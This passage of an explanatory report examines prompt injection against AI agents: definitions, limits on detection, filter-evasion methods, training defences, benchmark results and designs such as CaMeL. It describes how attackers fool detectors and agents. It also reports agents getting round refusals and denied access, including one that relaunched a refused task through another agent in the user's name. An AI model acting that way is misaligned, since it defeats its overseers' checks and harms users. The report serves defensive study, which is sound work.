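A better text classifier would not have solved the problem either, because the right response depended on the user's request, which the filter did not receive. The assistant should have replied to both emails if the user had asked it to confirm receipt, but to neither if the user had asked only for a summary. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that existing defences are weak partly because they judge the text an agent reads without checking whether the agent's behavior still fits the user's task.

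### Attempts at a formal definition

Researchers have tried to define prompt injection precisely since at least 2023, when *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) appeared. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, use a common form of the definition. A task consists of an instruction *s*, data *x* and a desired output *y*. The user's task is (*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ), and the attacker's is (*s*ₑ, *x*ₑ, *y*ₑ). The attacker turns the data *x*ₜ into contaminated data *x*_c, and the attack succeeds if

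*f*(*s*ₜ ‖ *x*ₜ) = *y*ₜ but *f*(*s*ₜ ‖ *x*_c) = *y*ₑ

where *f* is the model and ‖ means that one text follows the other. In words, the model does the user's task with clean data and the attacker's task with contaminated data.

This describes an agent that abandons one task for another. It fits Howard's quiz less well, because the assistants did everything the user wanted and then something extra. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) allows for such cases by separating the planted instruction from the attacker's intended outcome, which may include much of what the user requested. The original task and its constraints still determine whether the result is correct.

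Researchers can use these definitions to classify the outcome of an experiment, because they know both tasks, but the definitions don't give a filter a way to classify a text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a malicious prompt as a string designed to make a model execute a malicious task, which leaves open how to recognize a malicious task.

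Zhang, Bertran and colleagues define an injection as planted content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A buyer in a dispute, for example, can say why they want a refund but can't set the amount. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds that even when a user delegates authority to a source, the user's task and the governing policy still limit that authority. A manager who tells an agent to follow a supplier's delivery instructions has not authorized the supplier to change the price.

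This definition explains more of the difficult cases, but applying it takes judgment. Two people checked 111 draft test cases against its three conditions. They agreed on whether the attacker could have planted the text in 92.8% of cases, and on whether accepting it would cause the intended harm in 98.2%. They agreed in only 84.7% on whether the user's request settled the decision or named a source that did, even though the researchers had written the cases to make this explicit. Most people don't do that when they give an agent a task.

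### A limit on what any agent can tell

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit that applies however well an agent understands a document. In a situation *w*, the agent observes

*O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*))

where *z* is the information it has verified and *u* is everything else. Suppose that two situations produce the same observation. In one, a department head really did approve a payment, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. The agent has to act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

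PDF classifiers could not separate two files with the same feature values, but the files themselves differed, and a classifier with better features could have found the difference. However, the evidence that an approval claimed in a document is real may lie entirely outside the document, for example in a conversation between two managers.

The proof does not establish that such indistinguishable situations always exist. The agent can tell apart many that look alike by asking the user or checking a claim against company records, and seeing earlier requests can also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle certain requests and someone then asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the out-of-scope requests when it had no earlier requests to compare them with, and 7.0% after it had seen some legitimate ones.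 GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

Stating the limits helped more in another test, where an email thread combined a permitted request with one that the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent an unapproved external message in 34% of the scenarios, but in none once the user said that external messages needed approval. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%. Neither test involved an attacker, and a determined one might succeed more often. Still, the tests suggest that a system that knows the task and its limits can remove much of the strong advantage that this difference gives attackers against a filter that sees only the document.

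### False facts without any command

An attacker can also mislead an agent with visible text that contains no instructions. In one test case from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, a buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99, while the marketplace's own record authorizes $899.99. The agent resolves the dispute as the user asked, but may pay the wrong amount.

Their 90 cases cover a company assistant, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In each case, they kept the harmful result fixed and varied the topic of the planted text. The table gives the average success rate against five models, without a defence and with the part of DRIFT that detects and removes suspicious passages.

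| What the planted text is about | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| The goal the agent should pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule that applies | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The actions that are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a recorded value | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Removal cut the success rate of texts that stated a goal by 84%, but it cut the success rate of false statements about current facts by only 35%. In a closer analysis of two of the models, 78% to 85% of the texts about goals were completely removed, compared with only 26% to 34% of those about current facts or the meaning of a value. Texts of the second kind look like ordinary business information, which an agent often needs to do its job.

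Every user request in these cases named the source or record the agent should base its decision on, so a careful agent could have resisted the attacks. Real requests often don't name one, which could make the attacks more effective. However, the workplaces were simulated, and the attacks succeeded only 17% of the time on average without any defence.

Web pages pose a similar problem when a visible request looks normal but leads somewhere harmful. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested screenshot-based agents with six ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired. Each could lead to any of three harmful results, because the button's destination was in the page's code and not in the image. Legitimate websites display similar notices, so a filter given only the screenshot lacked the information to distinguish them from the harmful ones.

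False but plausible content therefore favors the attacker. The best defense is to check important facts, such as an amount or a link's destination, against a source the attacker doesn't control, but such a source may not exist. For example, if the user only wants to know why a buyer requested a refund, the buyer is the right person to ask. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues would classify a lie in the buyer's answer as misinformation, not prompt injection, and exposing it usually takes independent evidence. People also fall for false invoices, and a filter on wording can't be expected to catch them all.

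### The attacker also has to persuade the agent

A vulnerable PDF reader can't recognize an exploit and refuse to run it. An agent can ignore a planted instruction or warn the user about it, as Howard's assistants partly did. An attack therefore has two obstacles to overcome:

P(success) = P(passes the filter) × P(agent complies, given that it passed)

The defender benefits most if the texts that pass the filter are mainly ones the agent would ignore. That would follow if evading the filter conflicts with getting the agent to obey the text, as Zou and colleagues suggested for PIShield.

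The LLMail-Inject results support the idea. Attacks that the filters detected triggered the email tool substantially more often than attacks they missed. About 29,000 different texts triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the filter. Contestants found it hard to do both, even though they knew which defences they faced and could retry without penalty.

But 3,000 successes also show that the conflict is not absolute. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that received the detector's verdict and confidence score. It got past both detector and agent more than 90% of the time with three of the four detectors tested, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time with the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts had no obvious harmful intent, so the detectors could not have flagged them without many more false alarms. Zou and colleagues' suggestion therefore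 fails as a general rule, though it could still be right about their own filter, PIShield, which was not among the four.

The experiments of Zhang, Bertran and colleagues help explain why results differ. GLM-5 followed only 3 of the 79 texts about goals, rules, consequences or possible actions that the removal step had missed (3.8%), compared with 14.1% without a defence. The texts that got through were mostly weak, as Zou and colleagues would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern. With either model, false statements about current facts or the meaning of a value remained about as effective after they passed the filter. An attacker who can avoid giving orders therefore faces much less conflict between evading the filter and influencing the agent.

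The agents were also worse at recognizing these statements. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack, it explicitly called the text manipulative 43.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for GLM-5. For texts about the agent's goal, the figures were 69.2% and 37.5%. Both models were least likely to call a text manipulative when it misstated current facts or the meaning of a value. A language model classified these responses, so the percentages are less certain than the success rates.

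An agent that recognizes one version of an attack may still miss the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails as an injection, but accepted a revised version that misrepresented who had given permission. Across 150 scenarios, the revised emails succeeded 96.7% of the time and the originals 0.67%. The attacker in this test knew the agent's standing instructions, and no separate filter screened the emails.

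*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes agents that voiced uncertainty or even resistance and then carried out the planted command. A developer therefore has to check what an agent does as well as its stated reasoning. Even so, an agent that sometimes refuses gives the defender an advantage that PDF readers never did.

### When the filter can be misled

A filter based on a language model interprets the text it checks, so what the text says may influence the verdict. This could not happen with PDFrate, which does not interpret the text in a file.

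In known-answer detection, the filter gives a model a simple instruction with a known answer, followed by the document. If the answer is missing from the model's output, the model has probably obeyed an instruction in the document instead. In 2023, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* found this the most effective of the existing detection methods it compared.

Choudhary and colleagues found a basic flaw in the method. The check works only if the document can influence the detector, but an attacker who knows about the check can use that influence to make the detector give the expected answer. Their attack reduced the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, while the agent's own model did what the attacker wanted up to 88% of the time. One version, DataSentinel, was especially vulnerable because its designers had trained the detector to be easily influenced by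 the document.

Other filters don't rely on this weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that attacks succeeded 55% of the time against an unprotected agent running GPT-4.1, but that a model vulnerable as an agent can still detect planted instructions when a developer asks it to look for them. LLMail-Inject independently supports this. Its language-model judge caught 99.4% of attacks, compared with 60% to 68% for text classifiers, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it.

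This doesn't make such filters secure. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by trial and error to write attacks and tested it on seven defences, including PromptArmor. No defence both resisted the attacks and kept the protected model useful on ordinary tasks. That model had only about 4 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest agents.

An attacker may also want to disable a filter without getting anything past it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines denial-of-service attacks, which aim to make a service unavailable, on guards that use language models. It attributes the move toward such guards to the need for judgments that depend on context. The ability to interpret text makes these filters more useful but also gives attackers another way to interfere with them. Which effect is larger depends on the design, but attackers clearly gained in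 the case of known-answer detection.

### Agents vary from run to run and change with each release

A PDF classifier gives the same file the same score every time. An agent may respond differently to the same document on another run, so a single test is a poor guide to its behavior. This variation hurts an attacker who has only one chance but helps one who can try often, although repeated attempts may be less effective than a simple calculation suggests.

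Yin and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker on AgentDojo. Against GPT-5-nano, a single planted text succeeded 24% of the time, and at least one of ten differently worded texts succeeded on 38% of the tasks. The second figure would have been about 94% (1 − 0.76¹⁰) if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, so they tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks. Training the attacking model on more varied tasks raised the two figures to 52% and 75%, so improving the attacking model helped more than repetition alone.

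A new release can make an old attack less effective without stopping it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the best emails they had developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on other models. The emails succeeded 89.3% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on the later GPT-5.4. They also succeeded 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, so an attacker may not need access to the model a target uses.

The LLMail-Inject contestants wrote their attacks for Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. When the organizers replayed contest attacks on other models, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini. The organizers also generated 500 new texts from the techniques they had found. Ninety of them worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2, so a higher version number does not guarantee greater resistance, especially in a smaller model.

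Each release creates work for both attackers and developers, and neither side consistently benefits. Attackers can't be sure that a text developed on one version will work on the next, and developers can't rely on test results from the previous version.

| Difference | What carries over from PDFs | What fails | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions can have many wordings | Looking for what an attack must keep | Expecting to find it in the text alone | Attacker, less so if the defender checks actions and sources |
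| Task and authority determine what is an attack | Identical inputs get identical verdicts | Using a sandbox to settle what is malicious | Attacker, if the filter sees only the document |
| False facts can mislead an agent | Attacks can resemble normal content | Looking only for commands or hidden text | Attacker |
| The agent can refuse | An attack must pass the filter and still work | Assuming that whatever passes will succeed | Defender |
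| The filter may be a language model | Attackers exploit how a detector reads its input | Assuming that the text can't influence the verdict | Depends on the filter's design |
| Agents vary and change | Attacks can work on more than one target | Relying on a single test or a permanent fix | Neither consistently |

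## What limits the damage when a filter misses an attack?

Classifiers were one of several protections against malicious PDFs. Software makers also fixed the flaws that exploits needed, restricted scripts, ran the reader program in a sandbox, and rebuilt files without their active content. None of these measures depended on judging whether a particular file was malicious, so disguising a file to fool a classifier did not help against them. AI agents have rough counterparts to all four measures.

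### What else protected people from malicious PDFs

A patch stops exploits of the flaw it fixes, however well they are disguised. The 500 files that Xu and colleagues got past PDFrate and SL2013 relied on old flaws, so they would have failed in an up-to-date reader. But the researchers had selected files that worked in an old version of Reader, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many real attacks patches stopped. Patches also don't protect against flaws the vendor doesn't know about.

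Turning off JavaScript can stop an exploit for an unknown flaw if the exploit needs a script. It could have blocked the exploits for a little over half of the Adobe Reader flaws in Maiorca and colleagues' survey. However, with JavaScript off, forms can no longer add up totals or check entries.

Adobe put Reader in a sandbox in November 2010. The code that interprets a PDF runs in a process with few privileges, and a separate process decides whether to allow requests such as writing a file. An attacker who takes over the first process usually needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. In February 2013, Adobe patched a pair of flaws that attackers were already using together to take over Reader and escape its sandbox.

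Rebuilding, which vendors call content disarm and reconstruction, takes a file apart and writes a new one without scripts, automatic actions or attachments. A program that copies images or fonts unchanged can still pass on an exploit contained in them. A stricter method turns every page into an image and builds a new PDF from the images. Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, does this inside a sandbox. The new PDF has no working form fields or digital signatures.

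It is hard to say how much each measure contributed. Most of the flaws in the survey date from 2011 or earlier, which is consistent with the sandbox having helped once it was introduced. But attackers were also moving to Microsoft Office files, and the survey covers only a selection of flaws and doesn't count attacks.

### Giving the agent only the page image

A developer can apply the same idea to an agent by converting each page to an image and giving the model only that image. Text that doesn't appear on the page then never reaches the model. In Luo and colleagues' tests, this approach protected systems from mismatched fonts.

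The image still contains any visible instructions, along with text so small or faint that a person might overlook it. Most fixed attacks succeeded against the screenshot-based agents that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that most successful attacks in one benchmark involved agents operating a computer through its screen. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in those scenarios, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The tasks also differed, so images may not explain the higher rate, but working from images did not make the agent immune.

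Recognition also introduces errors. A model that misreads one digit of an invoice can pay the wrong amount even with no attacker involved. Extracted text avoids that error when it matches what the page shows, so a developer has to weigh occasional misreadings against the risk of hidden text.

### Training a model to disregard planted instructions

The closest counterpart to a patch is training the model to be less likely to follow instructions in a document. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested one such method on five open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering.

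Activation consistency training uses pairs of prompts. The first contains a task and ordinary data, and the second adds an inserted instruction to the data. Training adjusts the model until its activations for the second prompt resemble the original model's activations for the first. The model should then respond as if the inserted instruction weren't there.

The method compares activations only at the tokens that end both prompts. There are usually about six of these, including the markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply. For one pair, the training program minimizes

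*L* = Σ ‖*h*(*p*_wrapped) − *h*₀(*p*_clean)‖²

where *p*_clean is the ordinary prompt, *p*_wrapped is the one with the inserted instruction, *h* gives the activations of the model in training, and *h*₀ gives those of the unchanged original. The sum covers every layer and every shared token at the end. To preserve ordinary performance, the program adds a second error term, which measures how far the model's activations on harmless prompts have moved from the original's.

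Activation consistency training needs no answers, whereas a rival method trains the model to reproduce the original model's whole answer to the clean prompt, including its reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens. Shah and colleagues used the same 500 prompts with inserted instructions and 500 harmless prompts for both methods.

Both methods reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero on three of the five models. On a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, activation consistency training looked much worse than the other method. In one benchmark, 29.6% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.4% against the other method.

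The ranking of the two defences reversed when the attacker adapted, so a developer who had relied on the fixed test would have chosen the weaker one. Shah and colleagues trained a small language model to attack each defended model and gave it eight tries per test case. It succeeded in nearly every case against undefended models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded in 37.0% of cases against activation consistency training and 57.4% against the rival defence.

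Activation consistency training protected four of the five models against the adaptive attacker better than the competing method did, though neither gave Gemma-4-E4B much protection. The competing method protected the fifth model, Phi-4-reasoning, better but reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks. On the other four, activation consistency training tended to reduce accuracy slightly more.

Shah and colleagues tested a simpler setting than an agent that reads invoices. The models had no tools and answered a single prompt, and the adaptive attacker only had to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. The tests also did not include attackers who could calculate directly from the model's parameters how to change their text.

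### How well current models resist

The large AI companies also train their models against prompt injection, and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several tests use a benchmark of successful attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected from public competitions. The attacks are meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system, or send money. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

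| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | No filter for prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | No filter for prompt injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Whatever the public service included |

The figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the others, including the one for Google's Gemini, come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. All four models may now have newer versions. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, and Gemini 3.7 Flash predates Gemini 4.

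Progress has been fast. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 27.0% on the same benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt-injection tests, but warns that the newer model is more likely to follow certain malicious instructions.

But a low rate on this benchmark depends partly on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at its release. The later card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had also changed how its other safety classifiers worked during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

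In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, and retrained PDF classifiers also did best against the search that had produced their training examples. The external result of 8.5% is therefore more informative about unfamiliar attacks.

Results also depend on how strong the attacker is. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, without safeguards. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan trained a new attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 coding scenarios for training and testing. With 200 attempts per scenario and no prompt-injection filter, this attacker succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

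Anthropic thinks this attacker has unrealistic advantages, since a real one would not know the exact task and would risk detection after repeated failures. That is a fair reason not to treat the figures as forecasts, but they do show limits to the models' resistance that the fixed benchmark hardly reveals.

Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attackers eventually got through in 78.6% of cases when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. In a similar test of Fable 5.1 in September, attackers got through in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%), succeeding in two of 2,800 attempts.

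Fable 5.1's poor coding result came, unexpectedly, from attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack happened there. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been easier because they were the ones the classifier had not flagged. Even so, by sending requests to a different model, the safeguard against dangerous cybersecurity requests exposed users to these attacks.

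### Does anyone expect a complete fix?

The official advice is not to rely on a filter. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organizations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after every available measure. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

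He is wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Training models and marking which text is data can make attacks harder. But he thinks developers should concentrate on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model has read.

OpenAI likewise admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The same article reports that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In Anthropic's later test of 110 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven without safeguards and in none with them. Both results are good, but the later test used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not adapted to Opus 5.

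### Separating instructions from data by design

David C points developers to CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL assumes that an attacker can fool a model that reads untrusted text, so it doesn't let that model decide what the agent does.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a printing company if it is under $500.

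1. A planning model sees the request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to find the invoice, read the amount, look up the printer's account in the company's records, and make the payment if the amount is under $500.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, and it must return a number because the program asked for one.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. The amount came from the invoice, and the account came from the company's records.
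4. Before the payment, the software checks a policy. For example, the policy may accept an amount from an invoice but require the account to come from the company's records.

If the invoice contains an instruction to pay another account, the planning model never reads it. The instruction might mislead the second model, but that model can't add a step to the program or change the account. The protection doesn't depend on recognizing the instruction as an attack, so rewording it won't help the attacker.

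In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The first version, a few months earlier, had reported 67%. The proof covers the order of actions and the flow of data into them, which the design controls. It assumes that the user's request is honest and that someone has written suitable policies.

CaMeL also needs nearly three times as many tokens for a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. It can still act on false data. If the real bill is $180 but the invoice lists $480, the agent pays $480, because the policy allows the amount to come from the invoice. The planning model cannot write a complete program in advance when the user says only "do what the letter asks", because the steps are in the letter. The filters in AutoDojo also did worst on such requests.

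Later designs accept some of these limits in exchange for flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe several designs for different kinds of task. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so a document can't influence its next choice. DRIFT, which did comparatively well in AutoDojo, plans the permitted actions in advance but can revise the plan as the agent works. This makes it more useful for open-ended tasks, but also gives an attacker a chance to influence the revisions.

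### Permissions, confirmation and checks on actions

A developer can limit the damage without redesigning the agent. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email to a company can't see the customer list or pay the company's bills, because the stranger can't do those things either.

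Withholding the user's privileges from an agent that reads a stranger's document limits what an attacker gains after taking control, as a PDF reader's sandbox does. But many useful tasks, such as paying an invoice, need both the document and the privileges. A developer can divide the work so that the agent prepares the payment and a person or a separate program carries it out.

Requiring user confirmation is a weaker restriction but leaves the agent more useful. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It gave the model a policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before certain purchases.

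| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model much more than the newer one, which already made fewer mistakes. It did not reduce Astra's data disclosures. The test mainly measured the agents' own errors, so the policy might do less against a planted instruction designed to get around it. The policy was also only an instruction to the model. A confirmation step enforced by the surrounding software would still appear even if an attacker had persuaded the model that it was unnecessary.

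The person also has to notice the problem. A request to confirm "pay the invoice" gives little protection if it omits the account number. People may also stop reading confirmations if they are asked for them often.

Other systems use a second model to approve actions. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. When OpenAI tested what agents did after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of cases, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. But Astra looked for ways around other barriers, such as denied access, in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol.

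Even without an attacker, an agent can undermine a check that relies on unverified claims. Anthropic's internal monitoring found a case in which one agent refused a task because no human had authorized it, and Fable 5.1 then started another agent and gave it the instruction in the user's name. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but they show why software should record who gave permission instead of accepting a model's account.

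Output checks work best when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, as in the April 2026 test where ordinary software blocked every reply that repeated secret text. An email assistant that may write to anyone about anything is harder to check. David C therefore also recommends recording the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed actions may alert the operator before an attack succeeds.

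### What a filter adds to the other measures

Anthropic's coding test provides some direct evidence. Its prompt injection probes are an input filter, since they inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table shows the results for Gray Swan's stronger attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios. All four models could reason before acting.

| Model | Attempts that succeed, no filter | With filter | Scenarios with a success, no filter | With filter |
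|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

The filter made each attempt much less likely to succeed against three of the models, but hardly changed the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded. At Fable 5.1's average rates, an attacker would need about eight attempts per success with the filter and fewer than two without it, so the filter mostly delays the attack unless someone is watching for the extra failed attempts.

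The filter also cut the attack success rate by only 19% for Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, compared with 80% for Opus 5, probably because it caught many attacks that Sonnet 5 would have ignored anyway. A developer therefore can't predict how often attacks will succeed against a filter and a model together by measuring each one's failure rate separately and multiplying the two.

A check on actions may overlap less with the model's own resistance, because it examines what the agent is about to do instead of what it has read. Anthropic combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the browser test, this combination reduced the scenarios with a successful attack from 10 of 110 to none for Fable 5.1, and from 18 to one for Fable 5. The test measured the two safeguards together, so the filter's share of the improvement is unknown. The attacks were also not adapted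 to either safeguard.

A filter's usefulness also depends on which attacks the other defenses don't stop. In an agent built like CaMeL, a filter for planted commands adds little, because a command in an invoice can't change the plan. A check for hidden text could still help by catching an amount that the user can't see, which CaMeL would accept as ordinary data. In an agent with broad permissions and no other checks, an input filter may be the main protection against a stranger's document that could lead the agent to misuse the user's money. A filter prevents the most harm in such an agent, though a single miss also does the most damage there.
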